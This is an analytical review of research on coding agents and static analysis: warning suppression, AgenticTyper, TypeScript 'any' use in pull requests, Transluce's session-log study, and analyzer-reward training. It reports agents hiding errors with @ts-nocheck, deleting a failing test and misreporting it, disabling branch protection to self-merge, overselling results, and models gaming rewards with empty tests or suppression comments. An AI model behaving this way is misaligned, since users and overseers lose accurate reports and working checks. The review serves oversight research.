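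One of the researchers then inspected 291 of the results by hand, one for each rule in the dataset. Of the 191 warnings that the agent had called true, 186 were true. Of the 100 that it had called false, 81 were false, so the other 19 suppressions hid valid warnings. The researcher read the agent's reasoning while judging its verdicts, which may have made some verdicts seem more convincing than they were. Because the sample has one warning per rule, rare rules count as much as common ones, so 19% can't be taken as the error rate for all 304 suppressions.

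The automatic checks could not catch these mistakes, because a suppression comment satisfies all three. Of the 304 suppressions, 303 passed, so at least 18 of the 19 wrong ones passed. The checks are much more useful for repairs. Across the whole run, they would have rejected 249 incorrect first attempts.

Joos and colleagues consider a wrong suppression the milder error because it leaves the program's behavior unchanged. But it also removes a correct warning from the project. If the agent had given up instead, SonarQube would still report the fault and a developer could find it later.

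### Proving that a warning is false

One input that triggers the error is enough to confirm a warning, but dismissing the warning as a false alarm requires ruling out every such input, as Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*.

Their example comes from a sound driver for Android. The code rejects any user-supplied value above 16, then uses the value as the limit of a loop over a 16-element array. This check doesn't make the loop safe, because the program copies the 64-bit value into a 32-bit variable. A large negative number can pass the check and become 17 when copied, so the loop writes past the end of the array. A human reviewer and a filter based on a language model had both missed this bug.

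Li and colleagues collected 200 warnings about Android drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms. When GPT-5.5 decided which warnings to dismiss, it dismissed between 11 and 18 of the 40 bugs, depending on the method. In the researchers' own system, EVIDENT, the model only writes a small program that sets up the relevant code, and an analyzer that considers all possible input values makes the decision. With GPT-5.5, this system dismissed 102 of the false alarms and none of the bugs. (With only 40 bugs in the set, a true miss rate of a few percent could easily have gone unnoticed.)

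The methods that left the decision to GPT-5.5 were still 2.0 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate overall than EVIDENT, because they dismissed more false alarms. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether suppression is safe. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.93–0.94 for the best method on warnings from industry, but that figure doesn't separate real bugs wrongly dismissed from false alarms wrongly kept.

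General coding agents can also be good at recognizing false positives. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, gave security warnings to three of them. The best combination, SWE-agent with the model Claude Sonnet 4, recognized 95.5% of the false positives in a set of C and C++ warnings that postdated the model's training data. With a single prompt and no agent, the figure was 36.4%. The agents' advantage depended on the model, and Xiong and Zhang warn that more aggressive filtering also dismissed real vulnerabilities.

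Refusing to suppress any warning also causes problems. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) had models write server programs that had to accept connections from outside their container. The security analyzer Semgrep has a rule that flags the setting that allows this. The researchers instructed the models to put the task first if a warning conflicted with it, but the models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, typically leaving a server that could not be reached from outside. A метric based only on the number of suppressions would still give these programs a perfect score.

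### AgenticTyper: suppress and report

CodeCureAgent suppresses warnings that it classifies as false. *AGENTICTYPER* (Pohle, 2026) describes a system that also suppresses warnings it classifies as true, and reports them to people. The system is meant to add type checking to old JavaScript projects without changing what they do. Such projects may have no tests, so even a correct bug fix could break something that depends on the bug.

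The agents go through the TypeScript compiler's errors file by file and add types in comments. If fixing an error would change the code's behavior, they insert `@ts-expect-error` instead. If the error looks like a bug, they mark it for human review. If the code works but TypeScript can't describe it, for example because it relies on JavaScript's automatic type conversions, they write a neutral explanation.

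After every edit, the system compiles the file to plain JavaScript, compares the result with the original, and alerts the agent if the program has changed. At the end, another agent handles errors that involve several files. Unused `ts-expect-error` comments cause a compiler error, so dead comments can't build up as they did in Hu and colleagues' Python projects.

Pohle ran the system with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two company projects totaling 81,000 lines. It cleared all 633 initial errors in 20 minutes for $25, work that had taken an experienced developer a full day. But the agents often cleared errors by suppressing them, inserting an average of 409 suppressions per run over three runs. Pohle considers 383 of these necessary and 26 avoidable. Some of the avoidable ones were added because an agent had silenced a bug everywhere it showed up instead of once at its source.

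The comparison of compiled code shows that the agents didn't change the programs' behavior, but it can't show whether the types are right. A vague type such as `any` would pass just as easily. Pohle's three-page paper, written for a student research competition, also doesn't report how many suppressions the agents marked as bugs or how often those labels were correct, so the labeling, which is the most interesting part of the design, remains untested. Pohle has built only the first of three planned phases and intends to check the correctness of the types in later work.

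### Telling triage from gaming

Consider two suppressions in Python:

```python
import exporters.pdf  # noqa: F401 - importing this registers the PDF exporter

return "(" + text.split() + ")"  # type: ignore[operator]
```

The import looks unused, but loading the module makes PDF export available, so deleting the line would remove that feature. The second comment hides the crash in the `wrap` function from earlier. Both comments name a single rule and cover a single line. An agent that has carefully dismissed ten false alarms therefore gets the same suppression count as one that has hidden ten bugs. Four other pieces of information can help distinguish them.

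The most important question is whether the warning is true. For `wrap`, one call with any string is enough to tell. Dismissing a warning takes more work, as the sound driver shows, and the effort should depend on what could go wrong. Dismissing a possible memory error in a driver requires a proof, which an unused import hardly needs. Whether a style warning is true depends mostly on what the team wants. If a project has chosen a naming rule, a warning that enforces it is not a false positive just because the agent dislikes the rule.

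A directive's scope is easier to check, because a program can measure it. A well-scoped suppression names one rule and covers one line, or as little code as the analyzer allows. A file-level comment added for one false alarm is suspicious even if the alarm is false, because it also covers code nobody has looked at. Still, a narrow scope proves little by itself, and the comment on `wrap` is as narrow as mypy permits.

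A specific reason for a suppression gives a reviewer something to check. "Intentional param inversion" is a claim about two methods that the reviewer can look up, while "false positive" only restates the decision to suppress the warning. But an agent can write a convincing reason for a wrong decision. CodeCureAgent had to give a reason for each of its 19 mistaken suppressions, and in 11 of its 24 classification errors, the model had contradicted information it already had. Human developers don't set a high standard either, since Hu and colleagues found that many commits add or remove suppressions without giving a reason.

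Disclosure matters most when the warning is true. A project's owner may decide to live with a known fault for a while, and the technical debt in the Java projects presumably includes many such decisions. An agent usually works for someone else, but if it suppresses a true warning and says so, as AgenticTyper is meant to do, the owner can still make that decision. If it reports that the code is clean, the owner doesn't know there is a decision to make. This applies whatever led the agent to suppress the warning, even if nobody asked it to.

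It is easy to check automatically how broad a suppression is and whether it gives a reason, and a reviewer can check disclosure by comparing the agent's final message with its changes. Checking whether the reason is true is harder, and some cases will remain disputed. In the Java study, the two researchers independently sorted suppressions into categories and disagreed on 30 of the 340 annotations and 57 of the 368 entries from configuration files.

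## What pull requests and session logs show about deployed agents

Researchers can study how agents behave in real projects through pull requests and session logs. A pull request is a proposed change to a repository, which the project's maintainers can merge or reject. A session log contains the messages between a user and an agent, the commands the agent ran and sometimes its reasoning. A pull request can show that an agent declared a parameter as `any`, but usually not whether a compiler error prompted it. A log can show the error, the options the agent considered and what it told the user afterwards.

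### Finding type-related pull requests

Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle (2026), in *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, compared how agents and people use types in TypeScript. They expected agents to exploit the type system to pass checks quickly without fixing the underlying problems.

Lee and colleagues used AIDev, a public dataset of GitHub pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The dataset's paper, *AIDev* (2026), lists 932,791 pull requests, with a more detailed subset from repositories with more than 100 stars (similar to bookmarks). Lee and colleagues started with the 33,596 agent pull requests in this subset and 5,080 by humans, then narrowed them down in two steps.

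A program first selected pull requests that changed TypeScript source files and either mentioned types in the title or description or changed type declarations in the code. It excluded false matches such as the HTML attribute `type="button"`. GPT-4o then classified each remaining pull request as type-related or not, and a second GPT-4o agent checked the classification.

| Stage | Agents | Humans |
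|---|---|---|
| Starting set | 33,596 | 5,080 |
| After the pattern search | 1,083 | 655 |
| After GPT-4o's review | 545 | 269 |

Lee and colleagues label their starting set of 33,596 pull requests as TypeScript, but that is the size of AIDev's popular subset across all languages. Much of the first drop therefore probably comes from removing projects that don't use TypeScript.

Two researchers tested the filter by labeling 50 random TypeScript pull requests by hand. The pattern search found 85% of the type-related ones and classified 74% of the sample correctly. The GPT-4o step made no mistakes on the pull requests the search passed to it, but there were so few that a 6% error rate could easily have gone unnoticed.

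### Nine times as many uses of `any`

Agents added `any` 2.16 times per pull request on average, compared with 0.24 times for humans. This is the basis for the claim, in the abstract of the paper's first version (February 2026), that agents are nine times "more prone" to use the keyword. In the current version, from April, the ninefold figure is still in the text but no longer in the abstract.

The agents' pull requests added `any` nine times as often on average as the humans' did, but this doesn't mean they were nine times as likely to add it. If 30% of the agents' pull requests added `any` 7.2 times each and 10% of the humans' added it 2.4 times each, the averages would be 2.16 and 0.24, as in the study, but an agent's pull request would be only three times as likely to add `any` at all.

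The counts also varied a lot. Lee and colleagues report an effect size of 0.32, which is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation. That implies a standard deviation of about 6, nearly three times the agents' average, so some pull requests must have added `any` many times. But a few extreme cases can't account for the whole difference between agents and humans, because it was also clear in a test that compares ranks, which gives extreme counts little extra influence.

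Longer changes have more places where `any` can appear, and Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for length. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) gives median lengths for AIDev pull requests of all kinds: 52 changed lines for humans, between 61 and 96 for four of the agents, and 495 for Claude Code. If type-related changes have similar lengths, length could explain much of the difference for Claude Code but only a small part for the others.

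The human side of the comparison has several problems:

- **Missing code:** AIDev includes the changed lines of agents' pull requests but not of humans', as *AgenTag* (2026) points out, so researchers have to collect these separately from GitHub. Lee and colleagues' paper doesn't explain how they did so. If some of the human changes were missing and counted as zero, the human average would be too low.
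- **Different projects:** According to *AgenTag*, AIDev sampled its human pull requests from repositories with more than 500 stars, while the threshold for agents was 100. More popular projects may have stricter rules about types.
- **Hidden AI use:** *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) describes a check of 200 pull requests that AIDev lists as human. In 5.5% of them, the page showed that an AI tool had written the code or the description. Bot accounts had opened another 35 of the 200, or at least some of the same ones.

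Hidden AI use would make the measured difference too small. If agents had written 5.5% of the pull requests that Lee and colleagues counted as human, and had added `any` at the usual agent rate, the remaining human pull requests would average about 0.13 additions and the ratio would be 17 instead of 9. The missing code could lower the ratio. Agents in this sample probably add `any` more often than humans, but the ninefold ratio is much less certain.

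The agents also differed in how often they added and removed `any`. Cursor added it 2.46 times for each time it removed one, and Codex 2.34 times, while Copilot removed more than it added. These ratios are rough, because a diff normally shows an edited line as one deletion and one addition. An agent that renames a variable on a line containing `any` may therefore raise both counts without changing how strict the types are.

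### Casts, assertions and ordinary types

Lee and colleagues also counted how many different advanced type features appeared in each pull request. Claude Code averaged 6.74, the other four agents averaged between 5.50 and 5.96, and humans averaged 2.66. The features include two of the shortcuts described earlier, type assertions and the exclamation mark, and agents used both considerably more often than humans.

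But agents also used every other feature on the list more often, including those that make types more precise. They may write more type-related code of every kind per pull request, including the risky constructs. Showing that agents favor shortcuts would require comparing risky constructs with all the type-related code in the same change, or with the number of lines, and the paper's text gives neither comparison.

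Lee and colleagues conclude that agents prioritize successful compilation over sound types. They can't establish this from the changed lines alone, without running the compiler on the code before and after. Some of the new `any` types may have silenced an error. Others may have been part of new code that had never produced one, as when an agent writes a function for data from an outside service without describing the data's format. This also weakens type checking, but the agent isn't responding to an error.

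### Were the agents' changes easier to merge?

Lee and colleagues report that maintainers accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and 25.3% of the humans'. They find this surprising, given the agents' looser types, and suggest that technical debt may be building up unnoticed in these projects.

Maintainers also rejected more of the agents' pull requests (42.6%) than of the humans' (2.6%). Another 11.6% of the agents' and 72.1% of the humans' were neither accepted nor rejected. Among the pull requests that were decided, maintainers accepted about 52% of the agents' and 91% of the humans'. Agents therefore have the higher acceptance rate only if the many undecided human pull requests are counted as not accepted.

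The 25.3% looks even stranger next to Kraishan's larger sample, which contains 33,596 pull requests by agents and 4,027 by humans, in all languages and on all topics. The right-hand column below shows the share that maintainers merged, calculated from his counts.

| Author | Accepted, type-related TypeScript (Lee and colleagues) | Merged, all pull requests (Kraishan) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 60.3% | 83% |
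| Cursor | 50.6% | 65% |
| Claude Code | 50.0% | 59% |
| Devin | 42.4% | 54% |
| Copilot | 33.0% | 43% |
| All agents | 45.8% | 71% |
| Humans | 25.3% | 76% |

The five agents rank in the same order in both columns, and each has a rate 9 to 22 points lower in the type-related sample. The human rate is 51 points lower, which moves humans from second place to last. Type-related changes by humans might be unusually slow to reach a decision, or the data may be missing many of their outcomes. Either way, the 1.8 figure is weak evidence that maintainers prefer agents' type changes or overlook their faults.

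Acceptance also doesn't prove that anyone looked at the types. Kraishan found review records for only 5.4% of Codex's pull requests, although maintainers merged 83% of them. For Copilot, the share with review records was 51.2%.

He also followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days, which partially tests the technical-debt explanation. Projects reverted 11.5% of the humans' changes, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's. The other three agents' revert rates were statistically indistinguishable from the humans'. No agent's changes needed more follow-up commits per changed line than the humans' did. But these measures could easily miss the harm that type loosening does. A hidden misspelling like the one in `invoice_total` may go unnoticed in a rarely used function for more than 90 days. Kraishan also found reverts by searching commit messages, so he missed rewrites whose messages didn't mention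 a revert.

### Different tasks and unknown instructions

A fair comparison would give agents and humans the same tasks in the same repositories. Kraishan came closer to this than Lee and colleagues by using human pull requests only from 810 repositories that also had agent pull requests, limiting them to the months when the agents were active, and capping the number from any one project. This rules out some differences between projects, but people still chose which tasks to give to agents.

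That choice could raise or lower the number of `any` types. If agents are asked to convert old JavaScript files to TypeScript, they will find many values without known types and may use `any` for most of them in a first conversion. If human experts mostly tidy up existing types, their pull requests will remove `any` and rarely add it. Lee and colleagues' filter would count both kinds of work as type-related, and they warn that agents and humans may have worked on different kinds of tasks.

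The pull request data also lacks the users' instructions. An agent that used `any` disobeyed if the user had written "never use `any`", but it did what the user wanted if the request was for a quick prototype without worrying about types. Lee and colleagues explicitly exclude the effect of users' type-safety requirements from their study. Session logs are better evidence of whether an agent disobeyed, because they normally include the user's requests.

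### Transluce's study of real sessions

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined about 8,600 sessions with the Docent team at Transluce, an organization that builds tools for analyzing AI agents. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and from Transluce's own use of coding agents. The study measured two behaviors:

- **Overselling:** The agent gives the user a better picture of its work than the evidence in the log supports, for example by reporting that tests pass when it never ran them.
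- **Monitor evasion:** The agent weakens or bypasses a check on its work without the user's permission.

A language model, Claude Opus 5, judged every session against written instructions for each behavior. Another model drafted these instructions from a description and examples, and the researchers rewrote parts by hand and tried them on 100 random sessions. They read cases the judge had marked as severe and compared its verdicts with hand labels for a small set of sessions. They also had GPT-5.6 Sol argue that the behavior was absent in each severe case and then decide whether to overturn the verdict.

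This procedure should remove many false accusations, but the write-up gives no error rate for the finished judge. The procedure did less to find missed cases. The researchers found it hard to catch agents that mislead by leaving something out, such as a required review that never took place, because the judge has to check the whole log for an action that isn't there.

For monitor evasion, the judge first looks for a check that applies to the work, such as a test suite, a required review or a rule in the project's instructions. It then determines whether the agent weakened that check and whether the user knowingly allowed it. Examples of weakening include loosening a linter's configuration, marking tests to be skipped and lowering a coverage threshold. "Commit without running the linter" counts as permission, but "just get it done" doesn't.

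The judge's rules don't excuse bypassing a check, even if the agent tells the user or the check was raising false alarms. An agent that disables a faulty lint rule and says so can therefore count as evading a monitor. This standard is stricter than the previous section's distinction between triage and gaming. The resulting rate measures unauthorized weakening of checks, and only some of those cases involve deception.

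### How often severe cases occurred

A case counted as severe if the behavior was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching production. The rates differed sharply between the two collections.

| Collection | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 sessions | 1.8% of 4,788 sessions |
| Transluce's own sessions | 0.0% of 3,671 sessions | 0.1% of 3,627 sessions |

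The rate of each behavior is about 1.1% across both collections combined and about 2% in SWE-chat alone. The study's opening summary incorrectly gives the 2% rate as the rate across 8,600 sessions.

Even the SWE-chat rate depends heavily on one user, who accounts for almost half of the roughly 95 sessions with severe monitor evasion. Zhang suggests that this user's sessions stood out because they contained explicit code review rules, which gave the agents more to break. Many other sessions had no checks to evade, so the share among sessions with an applicable check must be higher than the overall 1.9%, although the study doesn't report it.

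The severe rate is also a poor measure of how often agents suppress warnings. Under the judge's instructions, a change has less serious consequences while it is on a separate branch, because a person can still stop it before it enters the main codebase. In one worked example, an agent used `--no-verify`, which makes Git skip the checks before a commit, when many projects run their linters. The instructions classify this as monitor evasion but not as severe, because no check had yet failed and the change went only to an open pull request. A single unexplained `# noqa` in a pull request would probably not be rated severe either.

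### Cases involving types, lint and disabled checks

In one SWE-chat case that closely matches the shortcuts in this report, an agent faced type errors in a project's TypeScript test files. In its reasoning, it considered either fixing all the errors or adding `// @ts-nocheck`, a directive that turns off type checking for a whole file. It chose the directive because that was faster, then wrote a loop to add it to the top of the TypeScript files in two directories.

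This is blanket suppression on a large scale. The log shows that the agent knew it could fix the errors and chose to hide them. From a pull request alone, a reviewer couldn't rule out that the agent had checked each error and found it to be false, or that it didn't know how to fix them.

In a second case, an agent had to convert a project's integration tests after removing a feature. One test kept failing, so the agent deleted it. In its reasoning, the agent noted the deletion and that the code now compiled and passed the linter. It then told the user that linting passed and that it had converted the integration tests, but didn't mention the one it had deleted. The claim about linting may well have been true, but a linter wouldn't detect the missing test.

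Other agents bypassed the merge gate itself. In one session, the repository's main branch required a passing automated check and an approving review. The agent waited for the check to pass, switched off both requirements, merged its own change and switched them back on. The merge triggered an automatic deployment. The agent had told the user only that it was merging, not that it was about to remove the review requirement. Anyone who checked only the repository's final settings would find both requirements in place.

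In their reasoning, agents often called such steps pragmatic, especially when the change seemed small. They often claimed that failing tests were unrelated to their work or had already been failing, but seldom checked. Such claims are easy to check by running the same tests on the code from before the agent's change.

Users' reactions don't always show whether they minded what an agent did. One agent repeatedly merged changes by overriding branch protection, and the user kept asking for more commits. That user may have been glad to skip the review, or may not have noticed. The judge treats approval as permission only if the user knew about the bypass. This rule is sensible for measuring what agents do without authorization, but it can't show what the user would have said if asked.

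The study doesn't compare models reliably either, because different people used different models for different work. A model that looks worse may have had harder tasks or stricter rules. Zhang suggests replaying the same tasks with each model.

None of these logs can show whether an analyzer reward caused a habit such as adding `@ts-nocheck`. Testing that requires experiments that vary only the training reward.

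### No reliable count of suppression comments

No published study appears to compare how often deployed agents and humans add suppression directives such as `noqa`, `eslint-disable` or `type: ignore`. Lee and colleagues come closest. They report figures for `any` and for type features, but their text gives no separate count of `ts-ignore`. Kraishan searched 1.35 million added lines of Python, JavaScript and TypeScript for security problems, unfinished-work markers and overlong lines, but not for suppressions.

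An unsigned web page, *code quality signals analysis*, claims that 71.6% of 1,304 conversations that contained errors in the coding tool Amp ended in workarounds. It also counts 2,283 suppression directives. The page defines "workaround" only by examples, so both figures remain unverified.

Kraishan has released his analysis code, and a better count could start with a small change to it that adds search patterns for the common directives. If agents suppressed warnings at the density Hu and colleagues found for Pylint comments in human projects, 1.1 per 1,000 lines, the added lines in Kraishan's data would contain about 1,500 directives, which should be enough for a rough comparison between the larger groups. However, the human figure covers all the comments that had accumulated in finished projects, so a fair comparison with humans would use comments they added in the same repositories over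 the same months.

Such a count would still include comments that an agent moved from one file to another and comments that don't suppress any warnings. It would miss rules that agents switch off in settings files. Researchers could find out what the new comments hide by running the analyzer on each change with suppression turned off, for example with Flake8's `--disable-noqa`, and then having people judge a sample of the warnings that reappear.

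## Training experiments that put analyzer output in the reward

Researchers can only find out whether an analyzer reward teaches a model to hide warnings by training a model with that reward and inspecting the code it writes. They have trained models with analyzer rewards in at least four experiments. The experiments differ in what else the reward contained and in whether the researchers used a held-out measure, which is a test or metric outside the reward that can show whether a gain is real.

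### Two early experiments

*Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback* (Jain, Adiole and colleagues, 2023) used a method called RLCF to train three small models to write Java. A program received a reward of −1 if it failed to compile or broke certain extra rules, such as a ban on unused variables. Otherwise, a second model compared the program with a known solution and predicted which of the two the trained model had written. The reward was higher when that prediction was wrong.

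Jain and colleagues added the judge because they expected a model rewarded only by the compiler to cheat, for example by ending every program immediately. Without the judge, the model did write programs that passed all the static checks but made no sense. They also trained the 350-million-parameter model CodeGen with an older method and a reward only for compiling. The share of its first attempts that compiled rose from 60.7% to 72.4%, while the share that passed held-out tests fell from 4.5% to 3.6%. The test set seems to have contained 194 problems, so this fall is about two problems and could be noise, but the extra programs that compiled did not solve the tasks. With RLCF, 71.8% compiled and 5.1% passed.

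In *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation* (2023), Steenhoek, Tufano and colleagues trained OpenAI's Codex to write C# unit tests. Their method, RLSQM, uses an analyzer that checks each test, without running it, for properties such as containing an assertion, calling the method it is meant to test, and having no conditional logic. Tests with invalid syntax earned −1, and the others earned a point for each property the researchers had chosen to reward.

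When Steenhoek and colleagues rewarded the original Codex for writing tests without conditional logic, it produced empty tests, which satisfy that rule, or repeated the same assertions and comments. They made training more stable by first fine-tuning Codex on good examples. Their best version also combined the rule against conditionals with a requirement to call the method being tested, which an empty test can't meet. In the end, 99.6% of the tests had valid syntax and 0.03% contained conditionals or exception handling.

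A test that calls the method and asserts that `true` is true would get the full reward. The researchers evaluated the model on projects it hadn't seen, but with the same analyzer that had supplied the reward. They left compilation, test results and coverage for later work, so the experiment doesn't show that the tests became better at finding bugs.

### REAL: type checks, security checks and unit tests

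In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe REAL, a training method that combines an analyzer with unit tests. They used it to train Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

For security tasks, Yao and colleagues wrote their own detector, which covers 18 kinds of weakness. One is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an input field and the program passes them on to the database. The detector traces user input through the program and reports a fault if the input can reach a database call without a recognized safeguard. They accepted more false alarms in order to catch more faults.

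To assess maintainability, the researchers ran mypy on solutions to programming puzzles. They set it to report type errors and also missing annotations, which it doesn't report by default. One example function converts temperatures but declares the temperature as a string, so mypy reports two faulty calculations and a missing return type.

A program gets a quality score of 1 if the analyzer reports no issues and 0 otherwise. Its functionality score is the share of unit tests it passes. The reward is the average of the two scores, or −1 if the program doesn't run.

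| Program | Quality | Tests passed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct, no warnings | 1 | 100% | 1.0 |
| half right, no warnings | 1 | 50% | 0.75 |
| correct, one missing annotation | 0 | 100% | 0.5 |
| empty file (if it counts as running) | 1 | 0% | 0.5 |

Because the quality score is all-or-nothing, fixing nine of a program's ten type errors adds nothing to the reward. A single `# type: ignore` at the top of the file silences all ten and raises a correct program's reward from 0.5 to 1.0. The reward therefore favors blanket suppression over partial repair, unless the researchers strip comments before running mypy, which they don't mention doing.

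Type loosening works too. Both of these headers would clear the warnings in the temperature example:

```python
def convert(t: float, from_scale: str, to_scale: str) -> float | None:
def convert(t: Any, from_scale: Any, to_scale: Any) -> Any:
```

Requiring annotations stops a model from deleting them, but not from using `Any`.

### What happened when REAL used one signal alone

Yao and colleagues trained additional models with only the tests or only the analyzer as the reward. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of solutions to 519 new puzzles that passed all the tests, the percentage with no mypy warnings, and the percentage that met both conditions.

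| Reward | 0.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 20 / 22 / 5 | 50 / 14 / 10 | 59 / 16 / 11 |
| tests only | 25 / 17 / 8 | 56 / 15 / 11 | 67 / 15 / 12 |
| mypy only | 4 / 99.8 / 4 | 47 / 94 / 44 | 56 / 94 / 54 |
| tests and mypy | 31 / 96 / 29 | 55 / 93 / 52 | 67 / 92 / 62 |

When mypy was the only reward, almost all of the smallest model's solutions were free of warnings, but almost none worked. Yao and colleagues saw a similar result in early experiments with a security dataset, where a model rewarded only for quality learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments.

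The larger models behaved differently. The share of the 7B model's programs without warnings rose from 16% to 94%, while its share of correct solutions fell only from 59% to 56%, even though the reward didn't require the programs to work. The small drop in correctness doesn't show whether the model learned to write accurate annotations or to avoid warnings with `Any` and `# type: ignore`, because neither changes what a program does.

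The smallest and largest models scored at least as well on the tests with the combined reward as with the test-only reward, and the 3B model scored about half a percentage point lower. Adding mypy therefore reduced correctness little or not at all. Telling the untrained 7B model to write maintainable code raised its share of warning-free solutions to only 23%, a much smaller gain than training produced.

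The security results are a stronger argument for analyzer rewards. On 85 database tasks, the untrained 7B model wrote code that passed the detector 88% of the time. After training on tests alone, which didn't penalize insecure queries, this fell to 6%, while the share of correct programs rose from 65% to 87%. With the combined reward, 86% of the programs worked and all of them passed the detector.

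Yao and colleagues also show code that the 0.5B model wrote at several stages of training on these tasks. At first the model inserted user input directly into the query text. Later it used a parameterized query, which sends the user's values separately from the command, and finally it also corrected the query's logic. The parameterized query is a real repair, so at least in this example the model earned the quality reward without gaming it.

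The unit tests measure correctness on problems that weren't in the training data. The quality scores are less independent, because the analyzer that produced them also supplied the training reward. Both security datasets include separate tests that check whether an attack works, which measure security better than the detector does. Yao and colleagues used these tests as an alternative training reward. Unsurprisingly, models trained on the detector scored higher on it than models trained on the security tests. They don't report how the detector-trained models performed on the security tests, which would have shown whether the programs had become safer or only better at satisfying the detector.

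For the type checks, the paper does not report how many `type: ignore` comments or uses of `Any` the generated programs contain, although a text search would find both.

### Pylint's score as the reward for diffusion models

Ouyang and colleagues trained two diffusion language models, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, with a reward equal to Pylint's score divided by 10 and no unit tests. Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill it in over many steps, whereas most language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) after another.

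The researchers fixed the Pylint version and the set of rules, and gave the reward only if the code parsed. They compared it with four other rewards:

- **Format:** the answer contains code that a program can extract.
- **Syntax:** the code parses.
- **Similarity:** the code resembles a reference solution.
- **Tests:** the share of unit tests that the code passes.

They trained on hard problems from AceCode, a set of programming tasks, using a variant of GRPO with ten attempts per problem. They then evaluated the models on three held-out, test-based benchmarks. HumanEval and MBPP contain mostly short, basic problems, and LiveCodeBench has harder ones from programming contests. A model got credit for a problem only if it solved it in all three attempts. Each cell in the table gives DiffuCoder's score first and Dream-Coder's second.

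| Reward | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pylint | 67.1 / 70.9 | 61.7 / 61.8 | 15.5 / 4.0 |
| tests | 53.9 / 69.1 | 60.8 / 61.9 | 14.9 / 3.6 |
| format | 65.2 / 68.3 | 57.7 / 60.9 | 14.0 / 8.1 |
| syntax | 52.0 / 67.5 | 58.3 / 61.9 | 7.3 / 7.7 |
| similarity | 65.7 / 70.3 | 60.2 / 62.5 | 13.8 / 7.5 |

Training DiffuCoder with Pylint's score as the reward beat training it with unit tests by 13 points on HumanEval and by less than one point on each of the other benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that static checking was the most reliable of the rewards that don't run the code. Static checking also shortened each round of attempts from 29.3 to 26.5 seconds.

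Most of the HumanEval gain may have little to do with Pylint. Training with the format reward, which any extractable code satisfies, gave a score of 65.2. That is 1.9 points below training with the Pylint reward, or about three of HumanEval's 164 problems. The results table has no row for the models before this training, so it doesn't show whether the Pylint reward improved DiffuCoder or the test reward made it worse.

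Dream-Coder's results on LiveCodeBench are harder to reconcile with a benefit from linting. Using Pylint's score as the reward led to a result of 4.0, about half of what the format, syntax and similarity rewards achieved. Adding Pylint to a mixture of format, syntax and test rewards lowered the result from 9.3 to 3.9, but adding it to a mixture that also included similarity raised the result from 9.3 to 11.1.

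Such reversals could be partly due to chance. Ouyang and colleagues used one random seed, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between repeated runs. DiffuCoder's LiveCodeBench scores are also erratic, at 14.9 with tests alone, 14.0 with format alone and 8.9 with both. Pylint's 0.6-point advantage over tests on that benchmark is therefore very weak evidence.

Ouyang and colleagues also found a problem with the mixtures that they call reward dominance. As they added components, the total reward rose during training, mostly because the models satisfied the easy components. The share of tests passed stayed low and noisy, so the total reward alone was a misleading measure of progress.

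### How a score that ignores correctness can help

GRPO scores each attempt against the others in its group, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same reward. If each attempt at a hard problem has a 1% chance of passing any test, all ten attempts in a group will fail every test about 90% of the time (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904).

Pylint can still distinguish between failing programs. Suppose two ten-statement attempts both fail the tests. One misspells a variable name and would crash, while the other runs but lacks a docstring (a written description of the function). Pylint's formula gives the first a reward of 0.5 and the second 0.9, and the second may be closer to a working solution. If training reduces crashes of this kind, some later attempts should pass tests even though Pylint has no information about the problem.

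This mechanism fits Ouyang and colleagues' finding that Pylint did best as a standalone reward on the hard training problems, while similarity to a reference solution worked better on easy ones. But once a program has no warnings, a Pylint reward gives the model no reason to make it solve the right problem.

The format-trained model may score well because it remains close to the original. Nearly every attempt soon earns the format reward, so the ten rewards in a group become equal and training largely stops changing the model. If rare and noisy test rewards damaged DiffuCoder, almost any milder reward would look better. Testing the original model on the same benchmarks would help show whether training with the format reward improved it.

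The scoring rule could matter too. A model that solves a problem in 80% of independent attempts succeeds three times in a row only 51% of the time. Training that makes the model more consistent can therefore raise its benchmark score without teaching it to solve anything new.

### Why short tasks leave little room for gaming

The models in this experiment could write at most 256 tokens, or perhaps 25 lines. They had no settings file to edit, no baseline to regenerate and no other files to move awkward code into. They also didn't see Pylint's messages during an attempt, so they couldn't respond to a particular warning. The reference solutions to REAL's puzzles are similarly short, averaging 152 tokens.

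Gaming is still possible in short answers. A Pylint suppression comment takes only a few tokens, and padding quickly raises a short program's score. If the models wrote suppression comments as often as the developers in Hu and colleagues' Python projects, about one in every 36 answers of 25 lines would contain a suppression. The rate is probably far lower in solutions to programming puzzles. But training samples so many attempts that some suppressions would probably appear, and any that raised the score would earn extra reward.

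Ouyang and colleagues don't report searching for suppression comments. They do report average answer length, and some mixed rewards produced much longer answers on HumanEval without improving accuracy. The extra length could be padding, but length alone doesn't show whether the added lines do anything.

### How much direct evidence there is

These four papers show that a reward from static checks can lead a model to cheat, but none shows that an analyzer reward taught a model to suppress warnings, and none reports any attempt to look for this. The table lists the shortcuts the researchers describe and shows whether a comment or annotation could have silenced the check.

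| Experiment | Could the model silence the check? | Shortcuts described |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | not compiler errors; possibly some of the extra rules | nonsense programs that compile |
| Steenhoek and colleagues | no directive described | empty tests, repeated assertions and comments |
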